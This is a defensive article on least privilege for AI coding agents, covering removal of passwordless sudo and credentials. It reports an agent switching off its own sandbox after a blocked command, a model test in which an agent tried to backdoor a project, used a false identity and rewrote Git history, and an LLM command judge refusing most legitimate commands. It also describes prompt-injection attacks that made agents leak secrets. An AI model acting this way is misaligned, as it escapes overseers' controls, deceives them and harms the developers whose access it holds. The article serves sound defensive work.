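# Least privilege for AI coding agents on developer machines: removing passwordless sudo and keeping credentials out of the session

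## Where a coding agent's authority comes from, and what a privilege floor is

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Developers usually start an agent from a terminal, and it runs under their account. Unless someone restricts it, the agent can do anything the developer could do from that terminal, including reading private keys, changing a company's cloud servers and, on some machines, taking control of the operating system without a password.

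The principle of least privilege, long established in security engineering, is that each program should have only the rights its job needs. For coding agents on ordinary Linux and macOS machines, a minimal version, which can be called a "privilege floor", consists of three restrictions that are in place before the agent starts. The agent cannot become root (the administrator account, which can override almost every protection on the machine) without a person's involvement. It cannot execute other programs that would make it root. It also holds no credentials for cloud services or for APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service.

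### From the model's output to a running process

When a coding agent uses `npm test` to test a JavaScript project, the model only produces text. It usually runs on its vendor's servers and outputs a structured request that names a tool (a shell) and gives the command as the tool's input. The harness, which is the software around the model, receives the request on the developer's machine and carries it out. The command therefore runs with the harness's rights, which the harness got from the terminal and the terminal got when the developer logged in. The model has no rights of its own on the machine.

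To carry out the request, the harness creates a new process and starts a shell in it. On Linux, the `fork` system call copies the calling process, and `execve` replaces the program inside the copy. The child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs at the `fork`, as the Linux man page *credentials(7)* documents, and `execve` preserves the real user ID, real group ID and supplementary groups. The shell then starts `npm`, which starts whatever test script the repository contains, and each new process inherits the same IDs. Code that runs a few processes later, and that perhaps nobody on the team has read, therefore has the developer's identity.

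The process also inherits the account's groups, some of which carry special rights. On a typical Mac, for example, members of `admin` may use administrator commands. According to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a child process also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are strings of the form `name=value`. Developers often keep API keys in these variables because programs can find them there without further setup. When a process opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the process's IDs with the file's owner, group and permission bits. So if a private key is readable only by the developer's account, the test script can read it too. These checks don't distinguish a command the developer typed from one the model proposed.

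The exception to this copying is a setuid program, an executable that runs with its owner's rights, often root's, whoever starts it. When a process calls `execve` on a setuid program, its *effective* user ID, which decides most permissions, changes to the owner's. The best-known setuid program is `sudo`, which runs a command as root after looking up the caller in a rules file and, normally, asking for a password. Administrators can turn off the password for some or all commands, which is called passwordless sudo. This saves a person at the keyboard a few seconds, but when an agent runs `sudo`, it removes the only step that required a human.

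A credential, in the sense that matters for agents, is any secret or live login that lets its holder act on a service: an API key, a token, a private key, a cloud profile, a session cookie. (The Linux manual uses the same word for user and group IDs, which can confuse anyone who looks these things up.)

A coding agent may act on instructions from people other than the developer, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and may follow a sentence in a file as if the user had typed it. Such text is called a prompt injection. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, calls this the primary threat to coding agents. The sources it lists include malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories, the instruction files that agents load on starting, and replies from external tool servers.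 Anyone who can write to one of these places may be able to steer a process that has the developer's rights.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Teachers still use them. For example, Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the original page to a computer security class. One of the eight is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when somebody suspects misuse.

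Another of the eight principles, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults". Access decisions should rest on permission, so that "the default situation is lack of access". They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer grants rights one by one and forgets one, a legitimate request fails, somebody complains, and the designer fixes it. If the designer instead starts from full access and forgets to forbid something, everything works, and the gap can stay open for years because normal use never touches it. The same holds on a developer's laptop. The developer will find out within minutes that an agent lacks a credential it needs, but normal work won't reveal that the agent still has an administrator's key from last year's project.

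Unix systems usually rely on what security researchers call ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person who walks up to it is allowed through. Its example is Unix file permissions. A program names the file it wants to open without presenting a key or permit, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

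Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, and ambient authority concerns how the program comes to use it, so a process could in principle have very little authority and still have it ambiently. In practice the two conflict because, as Miller and colleagues explain, Unix-type systems attach rights to accounts. One account covers the developer's editor, mail client, cloud tools and coding agent, so each of these gets the sum of what all of them need. An administrator can create an extra account for a particular program, they note, but this still does not separate one run of the program from the next. Operating systems have since gained ways to confine single processes, but by default the account still determines what a process can do.

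Ambient authority also explains why prompt injection does so much harm. Miller and colleagues retell Norm Hardy's 1988 story of the "confused deputy", in which a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. No protection malfunctioned, but the compiler was acting for two parties and had no way to specify whose authority it was using. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) apply the story to coding agents, which take instructions from both the person who installed them and whatever document they read last. They also argue that coding agents routinely invert Saltzer and Schroeder's default, since an agent inherits file, credential and network authority on installation, before it reads any untrusted text.

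*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) identifies a similar problem in cloud agents and calls it "ambient authority leakage". In its coding-agent scenario, the environment contains API keys that every shell command can access. An attacker can get the keys sent elsewhere by planting instructions in a README file, without exploiting any software flaw. The scenario is set in a container on a server, but shell commands inherit environment variables the same way in a laptop terminal.

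### The principle restated for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore, has a companion report on agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, starting with least privilege. An agent should have only the capabilities it needs for its current task and context, and that scope should change as the task changes. Wider access should need explicit authorisation, rather than being inherited from permissions assigned at deployment. They advise deployers, meaning whoever sets the agent up and runs it, to make sure that agents do not run with "excessive host-level access".

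This goes further than the 1975 version, in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about a program and its job. A compiler's job stays the same, but a coding agent may fix a typo and then migrate a database an hour later, so a fixed set of permissions will be too wide for one task or too narrow for the other. Adjusting permissions to each task would be better but much harder, because something has to work out what the current task needs. The companion report also presents its findings as exploratory.

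"Excessive" is also undefined, though some of the guidance that Bengio and colleagues survey is more concrete. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents not use administrator privileges, and guidelines from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Tencent Cloud ask deployers to establish a security baseline before deployment. According to the companion report, none of this guidance is legally binding yet. Vendors have voluntarily adopted some restrictions. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, as summarised in the companion report, describes agents with network access off by default and file edits confined to the project folder. Hegelich and colleagues' "routinely" is therefore fair for an agent installed without further precautions, but too strong as a description of all products.

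### The definition of the floor

A privilege floor is the minimum set of restrictions that must hold before an agent may start. It has three restrictions, each stated as an action that must fail. The phrase is descriptive and does not come from a standard, and an auditor would not recognise it as an established term.

| Condition | Attempt that must fail | What the agent loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
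| No root without a person | A non-interactive sudo command such as `sudo -n true`, which tries to run a do-nothing program as root and gives up if it would have to ask for a password | Silent use of administrator rights |
| No programs that grant root | Starting, from the agent's account, any program that would give that account root | Other routes to root on the same machine |
| No cloud or API credentials | Finding a usable credential anywhere in the session, meaning the run of the agent and all the processes it starts | Power over services outside the machine |

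The floor holds only if all three attempts fail. Each condition is stated as a failure because excess authority causes no error message in normal use, so somebody has to look for it. A probe is a test command that makes the attempt and passes when the system refuses. It has to run under the same account and with the same environment as the agent, or it tests the wrong process.

The sudo condition and the condition on root-granting programs overlap. If the agent's account cannot execute `sudo`, the non-interactive attempt fails. A machine where `sudo` asks for a password also passes the sudo test, but the account can still run `sudo`, and a developer who types the password at the wrong moment may let the agent use `sudo` for a short time. The separate sudo test is still worth keeping because it is a single line, does no damage, and catches passwordless sudo, which people turn on for convenience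 and then forget.

The definition includes timing because a child process gets a *copy* of its parent's environment. If the developer deletes a key from the terminal's environment while an agent is running, the agent and every process it has started still have their own copies.

Most harnesses need a key or login for the model service, and the harness is part of the session, so under a strict reading nearly every agent running today fails the third condition of the definition. The strict reading seems right, because a key to a paid model service is a real credential that thieves can use. Agents can meet the condition with a credential broker, a separate process that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. Until a broker is in place, the model key should count as a documented exception.

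### What the floor is not

A privilege floor is a state that one can check, and a sandbox is one tool for achieving it, though people new to the idea often confuse the two. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. A good sandbox can bring an agent up to the floor, but so can a plain second account with few rights and no secrets. A sandboxed agent can also be well below the floor. One of Goel's examples is an agent that runs inside a container but holds Amazon cloud credentials and uses them while it works through untrusted code. In other respects, the floor protects less than a sandbox does, because an agent that meets all three conditions can still delete the source code it is working on or send it to a stranger.

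People disagree about which controls to prioritize. NVIDIA's mandatory controls restrict network access, writes outside the project folder and writes to configuration files. NVIDIA only recommends keeping secrets away from the agent and, where possible, running the agent under its own user. The argument for this order is that a stolen key is of little use to an attacker if it can never leave the machine. However, the agent can misuse a key itself. If the developer has allowed connections to the cloud provider, which is likely when the key is there for a purpose, the agent can delete a database over a permitted connection. A careful setup would both restrict the agent and keep secrets away from it, but someone who implements only NVIDIA's mandatory controls may still fail the third condition.

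Approval prompts work on individual actions. The harness shows the developer a command and waits for approval before running it. This depends on the developer's attention, and NVIDIA's team warns that developers get used to approving without reading. The prompt also shows only the command, so a developer who approves `npm test` may not know that the script it runs has changed. The privilege floor needs the developer's attention during the work only when a task requires root, which is rare.

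A list of forbidden commands allows everything that nobody remembered to exclude, which is the arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. NVIDIA's team adds that a check inside the harness can inspect a command only before it starts, and cannot monitor what the resulting process does. Hegelich and colleagues tested a fixed pattern list, which stopped 43.9 per cent of the attacks in their test set and blocked no legitimate work. A small language model that judged each command stopped every attack but also refused 98.3 per cent of the legitimate commands. The exact figures deserve little weight because Hegelich and colleagues wrote the test set themselves and were comparing these methods with a system of their own design, but even without the figures it is plausible that a pattern list misses many attacks.

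Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions and refuse harmful ones, but this training can fail. Goel ran a small agent built on GPT-5.1, a model OpenAI has since superseded, ten times on a repository with injected instructions, and in nine runs the agent did something outside its task. Ten runs of one older model in a purpose-built setting are weak evidence of today's rates, which may be much lower. A model that falls for fewer injections will cause fewer incidents, so Hegelich and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that security is a property of the architecture and not of individual models. Still, the privilege floor changes what happens when an agent tries something harmful, and a developer can check that with a few commands. Training changes how often the agent tries, which a developer has no comparable way to check.

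### Two test cases

An agent may have no route to root but run in a terminal whose environment contains an administrator's key for the company's cloud account. It meets both conditions about root but fails the third, so it is below the floor. This is the right verdict because, although the laptop is fairly safe, the key may let its holder delete backups, read customer data, create new accounts and rent expensive machines. Root on the laptop would add nothing to that list, so checking only whether the agent can become root would miss the danger.

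In a harder case, the administrator's key is replaced with one that can only read a single folder of test data. The third condition still fails. This is probably too strict in terms of harm, but a script can check whether a credential is present, while whether it is narrow enough depends on what the folder contains and what else the key opens. A developer may reasonably decide to give the agent the narrow key. The agent then has the key through an explicit authorisation of the kind the Singapore companion report calls for, rather than because it happened to be in the environment.

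The second case is an agent with full root rights inside a disposable virtual machine that contains no secrets. Taken literally, the definition puts this agent below the floor because a sudo probe inside the virtual machine succeeds, yet it can do less harm than the agent with the cloud key. Its root rights apply only to the guest system, including the guest's kernel. To affect the developer's computer, the agent would need a flaw in the hypervisor or an opening that someone made on purpose.

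The two conditions on root apply to the developer's machine and to any other system that outlives the session or holds something worth protecting. The agent in the virtual machine therefore meets the floor if the description is accurate, which is less common than it sounds. If the host shares a folder with write access, root inside the guest can change real files on the host. A container does not automatically qualify, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel; NVIDIA recommends virtualization for this reason. Someone must also actually dispose of the virtual machine, because secrets and code accumulate in any environment that people keep. Once a developer logs in to a cloud tool inside it, the setup becomes the previous case with root added.

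## The argument for removing authority before the agent starts

The case for a privilege floor rests on four premises:

1. A coding agent inherits the authority of the developer who starts it.
2. It will sometimes do something the developer did not want, whether by mistake, through prompt injection, through a malicious package, or by going beyond its task.
3. Human approval does not reliably catch this.
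4. An agent cannot misuse a right it does not have, whatever the model does.

If all four premises are true, a developer should remove the rights a task does not need before the agent starts. This conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that removing a right does less harm than it prevents. Removing an administrator's key that the task never uses does almost no harm. If the task needs the key, the four premises don't settle whether to remove it, and the developer has to weigh the benefit of keeping it against the risk.

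Most of the disagreement is about how often agents do harmful things and how well people catch those actions. There is less dispute that an agent inherits its developer's rights, because operating systems work that way. It is also nearly self-evident that nobody can misuse a right they lack, although this holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### What the agent inherits

Researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) ran a test, covered in Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), in which a coding agent followed the setup instructions in a malicious repository and gave them an interactive shell. The shell inherited the developer's privileges because the agent was already running in the developer's account, so the researchers did not have to break into it.

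How useful such a shell is depends on what the account can reach. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, detected about 29 million secrets on GitHub in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*. More than 24,000 of them came from configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to outside tools. Documentation for MCP servers often recommends storing credentials in those files. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in these findings, and its chief executive used the report to call developer laptops "a massive attack surface" and to mention the company's laptop scanner. The count also covers secrets that ended up on GitHub, so it doesn't measure how many are on a typical laptop. It does suggest that many developers keep secrets in project files, which an agent reads first.

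The argument still applies even though some vendors, including OpenAI, now confine their agents by default. These vendors have accepted the argument but applied only part of it, because an agent with limits on editing and networking can still read a key.

### Why agents do things the developer did not want

Credentials can leak without an attacker. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program may save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub for these files and other traces of coding agents and found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, including a production database password and an administrator's cloud key, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed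 secrets, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file.

These numbers may overstate the problem. Apiiro classified the credentials by format and context without testing them, as menow.fr's *Claude Code* points out, though one company confirmed that its key had been live. Only about 1% of the published settings files contained a secret. Claude may also be listed as a co-author just because a developer told it to commit everything. Even so, these look like ordinary mistakes in which an agent helped publish a password it had no reason to publish.

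Prompt injection can let an attacker use the agent's access. In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI had GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, read a web page that contained hidden instructions. Copilot was in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without asking. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the contents of a file of production secrets reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. One model complied in half the attempts, and two others refused. Users who leave model selection on automatic do not see which model they get.

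GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability and, according to Heaton, pointed to the user's own choices. That is a fair reply about blame, since someone who turns on autopilot accepts some risk. But it leaves the problem unfixed, so developers should keep such files out of the agent's reach themselves rather than wait for a fix.

Attackers also use injection outside the laboratory. The security firm Forever Security found an instruction file planted on a customer's computer, meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the attack. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the tests the firm then ran. Codex complied in more than 90 per cent of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package. Claude Code was much harder to fool, but a different attack made it give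 away the user's login token about half the time, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. Forever sells protection against such attacks and designed the Claude test to succeed. Its percentages indicate what a persistent attacker might achieve, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

Malicious packages are a more familiar danger, and one of them used coding agents. On 26 August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool downloaded 4.6 million times a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The versions stayed online for just over five hours. The malware took SSH keys (which log a developer in to other machines), npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from the environment (Kurmi, 2025). GitGuardian counted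 2,349 distinct leaked secrets, most of them GitHub tokens.

When installed, the Nx malware ran a script that checked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it started the agent with the safety checks off and told it to search for sensitive files without using `sudo`. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", the practice of attacking a machine with trusted programs already on it. An installed agent is useful for this because it already runs under the developer's account and can use context to identify which files matter.

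On 29 October 2026, somebody published a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, and the code editor Cursor offered it in its marketplace for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the macOS security firm Phorion found that the extension tried to give the attacker a permanent remote login. It also found that the extension sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could use those names to decide which machines to target first.

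Finally, an agent can exceed its task without an attacker steering it. In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When challenged, it used a false identity and rewrote the project's Git history. We can infer little from this test about how often agents do such things on developers' laptops, but it counts against the assumption that an agent will stay within its instructions unless someone tricks it.

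The Nx script and the Cursor extension would have done harm even on a machine with no agent. Restrictions on the agent's session do not help when a developer personally installs a malicious package or editor extension under an account that holds keys. They do help when the agent runs the installation, because the package's script then inherits the agent's reduced rights. Coding agents routinely install packages, so this covers many cases, but what developers install themselves remains a separate problem.

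### Whether better models make the floor unnecessary

The evidence above partly supports this objection. Two models refused the instructions in Adversa's test, and Claude Code resisted far more than Codex did in Forever's test. If models keep improving, injections that work today may stop working, and developers will have put up with a restricted agent to guard against a problem that went away.

A small risk per session can add up to a large one over many sessions. Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent does something seriously harmful in one session out of 1,000 and that a developer runs 2,000 sessions a year. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in the year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. A model ten times as reliable lowers this to about 18 per cent for one developer, but for a company with ten such developers the chance is again about 86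 per cent. Real sessions are not independent, since one poisoned package can reach every developer in the same hour, so bad events will probably come in clusters.

Many failures also occur outside the model. Elad Meged, who builds agents for automated penetration testing at Novee Security, extracted secrets from the build pipeline in which Anthropic runs Claude Code on its own repository. He told Help Net Security, in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), that the injection was "just the delivery mechanism". The vulnerabilities were in how the harness determined what to trust. It approved a command that looked safe, then published the output by default, which leaked a secret. Nobody watches each step of a build pipeline, so the finding applies best to laptops where agents run unattended. A more careful model might have declined the command, but the harness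 would still have been vulnerable. The model's judgment also doesn't matter when a package's install script reads the keys directly.

Better models are also better at finding and using whatever authority is available. GitGuardian's researchers gave an agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight, and it started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), which draws on GitGuardian's material, adds that the model declined to use the credentials it found, so training did prevent the last step. The agent was a build of a penetration-testing framework, which makes its search for secrets less surprising, but the result shows how quickly a capable agent can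 find them.

### What approval prompts catch and miss

Approval prompts would reduce the need to remove authority beforehand if people noticed harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted a malicious instruction into each of 500 README files. Agents that followed these files sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85 per cent of cases. The researchers also asked 15 people to review three files of this kind each and flag anything unusual, and nobody identified the malicious instructions. The article's percentages work out to 24 of the 45 reviews noting nothing unusual, 18 commenting on grammar or wording, and 3 suspecting something inappropriate without finding it.

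Fifteen people is a small sample. Even if one person in six could spot such instructions, about one in fifteen groups of that size would include nobody who could. The participants were also reading documents, and people might be more alert when an approval prompt shows them a command that is about to run. But the participants had been asked to look for oddities and had no work of their own to get back to, which made noticing the instructions easier than it would be for someone who gets a prompt in the middle of a task.

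That study measured detection. It did not measure approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts. The evidence for fatigue is mostly testimony. NVIDIA's AI Red Team warns of it, and Cybernews suggests that developers who are interrupted too often may stop checking commands. Gal Weizman of Forever Security makes the same point about a different prompt. His firm reported flaws in the browsers built into coding tools, but Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the tools already prompt developers to say whether they trust a project folder. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) quotes his reply that the tools are unusable in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman was disputing the companies' decision when he said this. Approval fatigue is plausible, but this evidence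 is too weak to estimate how common it is.

The passwords Apiiro found in settings files were there because developers had approved commands containing them and chosen not to be asked again. Many of those commands were probably harmless in themselves, and wanting fewer interruptions is reasonable. But the prompt was meant to make developers check each command, and their approvals saved live passwords in plain text, presumably without their realising.

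Even an attentive developer sees only the command, not what it will trigger. In 0DIN's test, the repository contained no malicious code, and the harmful part arrived from elsewhere only when an ordinary-looking setup command ran. 0DIN's researchers recommend that agents show what a command will execute. This would help, but it is hard to do completely because programs can decide what to run next while they are running.

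Permission prompts also protect only while they are on. Copilot's autopilot mode removes them for users who want speed, and the Nx malware started its agents without them. According to *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, responded to Apiiro by recommending the product's Auto mode over manually managed permission lists. Auto mode may well be safer than a long list of forgotten approvals, but it leaves more of the decision to software, so protection again depends on whether the software judges correctly.

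Prompts seem to work when they are rare and concern something important, as their defenders argue, and removing authority before the agent starts helps meet both conditions. If the agent has no cloud keys and can't become root without the developer's approval, most of its commands can do only limited damage and don't need a prompt. The developer then sees a prompt only when a task needs more authority, and so has a reason to read it.

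### What removing a right achieves

The final premise holds only if the right is actually removed. Forbidding its use through a setting is not the same, especially if the agent can change the setting. During Forever's tests, the agent in Cursor responded to a blocked command by switching off its sandbox and trying again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. Weizman told Help Net Security that organisations should assume agents may try this. The agent's account must therefore be unable to lift the restriction.

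Authority must also be removed from every place the agent can reach. In GitGuardian's test, one of the credentials the agent recovered was a cloud key that had been committed and then deleted in the next commit. The key was still recoverable because Git keeps old versions of files. A developer who checked only the current files would have concluded that the repository was clean.

If an agent really lacks a permission, the protection does not depend on foreseeing the attack. When Meged reported holes in Anthropic's pipeline, Anthropic fixed each one, and he considered the fixes neither inadequate nor lazy. But each fix still helped him work out where to look next, and in the final round he recovered secrets through a channel that had survived all the earlier fixes. Any one way out of the pipeline was enough for Meged, so Anthropic had to find them all. If the pipeline had held no secrets,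 he could not have recovered any by any route.

Developers have to remove authority before the agent starts because theft is fast. Microsoft disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an attacker's agent found a leaked credential on public GitHub, signed in with it, and began pulling data from a store of secrets five minutes after the search began. When some of its requests failed, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help, according to Help Net Security. A developer will usually need more than five minutes to notice a leak, identify the key and revoke it. Revoking the key limits further damage but cannot recover data already taken.

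The most practical objection is that developers will restore the access they removed. When an agent reports that it cannot deploy without a key, a developer in a hurry will paste the key into the terminal and leave it there. Developers will also soon abandon restrictions that make ordinary work miserable. To reduce the problem, they can remove only the access their usual tasks do not need, which for editing and testing code is often every cloud credential on the machine. A check at the start of each session can also catch access restored in an earlier session before it becomes permanent.

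### Root and credentials guard against different harms

The attackers in the Nx case did not need root, because the developer's own account can read SSH keys, npm tokens and environment secrets. Removing passwordless sudo alone would not have protected them. The instruction not to use `sudo` probably helped the attackers, since a password request might have alerted somebody.

| Incident | What the attacker obtained or tried to obtain | Did it need root? | Condition of the floor that bears on it |
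| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Keys, tokens, wallets, environment secrets | No | No credentials, if the agent's session runs the installation |
| Copilot CLI test, October 2026 | A file of production secrets | No | No credentials |
| Forever's test of Claude Code, October 2026 | The user's login token | No | No credentials, including the harness's own login |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | A permanent remote login and an inventory of credentials | For one step, on most Macs and Windows machines | No root, in part |

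The extension is the one incident here in which administrator rights mattered. According to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), Cursor said that a key step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. That step turned on the machine's SSH service, which the attacker's planted login needed to work. Phorion also traced the failure on Macs to a faulty check in the malware, so missing rights may only partly explain it. If SSH was already running on a machine, the attacker didn't need administrator rights.

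Stolen credentials also spread the damage to other people. In May 2026 an attacker used GitHub credentials leaked from one Nx developer's machine to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. It was available for about 11 minutes and targeted secrets for npm, GitHub and Amazon's cloud, as well as Claude Code's configuration, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026). The Nx team said a few users were compromised. The GitHub credentials let the attacker publish the extension, which root access to the first developer's laptop would not have allowed by itself.

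Attackers did not need root in these cases because the secrets were in the same account as the code they were running. If a developer moves the credentials to another account on the same machine, ordinary file permissions keep the agent from reading them, but only if the agent cannot become root. An agent with passwordless sudo could override those permissions and read the credentials anyway.

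## Passwordless sudo: what it grants, how to remove it and how to test for it

If an account can run every command through `sudo` without a password, any program running under it can act as root by putting `sudo` in front of a command. Some machines come with passwordless sudo already enabled. Removing it often means deleting one line from a configuration file, but other settings can also enable it, and the obvious test for it can give a misleading result.

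### How sudo decides

Sudo's rules determine whether an account may run a command and whether it must authenticate first. If it must, sudo normally asks for the developer's own password, not root's. The manual page *sudoers(5)* describes these rules for the original version of sudo, which Todd C. Miller mainly wrote.

Most sudo rules are in `/etc/sudoers`. That file usually contains a line that makes sudo also read the files in `/etc/sudoers.d`, so that installers can add rules without editing the main file. Company machines may also get rules from a central directory server.

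Each rule has the form "who where = (as_whom) what". This one gives full access:

```
dev  ALL = (ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL
```

Read aloud, it is: "The account `dev` may, on any machine, as any user, without a password, run any command." The `ALL` before the equals sign is about machines because a company can share one rules file among many of them. A narrow rule looks similar:

```
dev  ALL = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart postgresql
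```

This rule lets the account `dev` run one program as root on any machine without a password, but only with these exact arguments, which restart the PostgreSQL database.

A name that starts with `%` is a group. On Ubuntu, the `%sudo` rule allows every command but doesn't have the `NOPASSWD` tag, so members of the group can run anything but must give a password. The equivalent group on a Mac is `%admin`. An account can therefore have full rights even if its name appears nowhere in the rules.

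If several rules match a command, sudo applies the last one, even when an earlier one is more specific. For example, if the main file has a group rule that requires a password and then loads the drop-in directory, where a file contains the full-access rule above, `dev` needs no password. Adding a stricter rule at the top of the main file doesn't change this, because the drop-in rule still comes later.

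Sudo can also skip authentication without the `NOPASSWD` tag. The line `Defaults:dev !authenticate` turns off authentication for the `dev` account unless a rule explicitly requires a password. The `exempt_group` setting turns it off for a whole group, even when a rule explicitly requires a password. Searching the rules only for `NOPASSWD` will miss both settings.

### Cached authentication

After a user enters a correct password, sudo stores a record and doesn't ask again for a short time, which depends on the version. The default in *sudoers(5)* is five minutes. Ubuntu has used sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in Rust, since release 25.10, according to its *System utility replacements*. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)* gives 15 minutes for sudo-rs. An older Ubuntu manual page also gives 15 minutes for Ubuntu's package of the original sudo.

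By default the record is valid only in the terminal where the developer typed the password, and only for that login session. If a process has no terminal, sudo ties the record to its parent process instead. In the original sudo, the setting `timestamp_type=global` shares one record among all of an account's sessions. *sudoers-rs nolonger seems to support timestamp_type* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that sudo-rs always ties the record to one terminal.

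This matters when a developer installs a package with `sudo` and then starts a coding agent in the same window. The agent can use `sudo` until the record expires if the harness runs commands in that terminal session, but the record doesn't apply if the harness opens a new session. Few developers know which their harness does, and an update could change it, so it is safer to assume the agent can use the record.

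The record can also last longer than its nominal five or 15 minutes. By default, each successful `sudo` command renews it, so an agent that uses `sudo` every few minutes may never reach the limit. *sudoers(5)* also allows a negative timeout, which keeps the record valid until the machine restarts, so entering the password once amounts to passwordless sudo until then.

The command `sudo -K` deletes all of the account's cached sudo authentications, in every terminal, and needs no password, so a script that launches the agent can run it first. The line `Defaults timestamp_timeout=0` in the sudoers file makes sudo ask for a password every time. That is irritating for someone who administers the machine all day, but barely noticeable for a developer who needs root twice a week.

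### Removing it

A mistake in the rules can stop everyone from using `sudo`, which is serious if there is no other way to become root. The procedure therefore starts by making sure there is another way.

1. Open a second terminal, become root in it with `sudo -i`, and leave it open. Changes to the rules don't affect a root shell that is already running. Check too that the developer account has a password, since sudo will soon ask for it.

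2. Find the rules. Run `sudo -l` from the developer account to list what it may do. Then search the files from the root terminal:

   ```
   grep -rnE 'NOPASSWD|authenticate|exempt_group' /etc/sudoers /etc/sudoers.d
   ```

   If `sudo -l` shows a right that this search doesn't explain, the rule may come from another included file or from a directory server.

3. Edit the rules with `visudo`. This program locks the file, so that two people cannot edit it at once, and checks the syntax before saving. It doesn't normally open files in the drop-in directory, so name the file, as in `visudo -f /etc/sudoers.d/dev`. Delete the line, or delete only `NOPASSWD:` if the account should keep the right but give a password.

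4. Run `visudo -c`, which checks the main file and everything it includes. According to *visudo(8)*, checking a drop-in file by itself is not sufficient, because sudo evaluates all the rules together.

5. Open a fresh terminal as the developer and run `sudo -k -n true`, which should fail. Then run `sudo true`, which should ask for the password and succeed. Close the root terminal only after both.

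If `visudo` finds an error, it offers to save the file anyway. It's safer to decline, because sudo will encounter the same error. Sudo 1.9.3 and later ignore the faulty part of the line and continue, but older versions don't run at all.

A developer who is unsure about deleting a drop-in file can rename it instead. Sudo skips drop-in files with a dot in their names, so renaming `dev` to `dev.off` disables the file but keeps its contents. For the same reason, a restriction in a file called `agent.conf` has no effect.

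### Cloud images and development containers

Rented servers and containers often come with passwordless sudo already enabled, without the developer choosing it. Ubuntu's standard cloud images create an account called `ubuntu`, and the setup program cloud-init writes the full-access rule for it to the drop-in directory when the machine first starts. The account has no password because people log in with an SSH key. Microsoft's container images for its editor VS Code give an account called `vscode` passwordless root inside the container.

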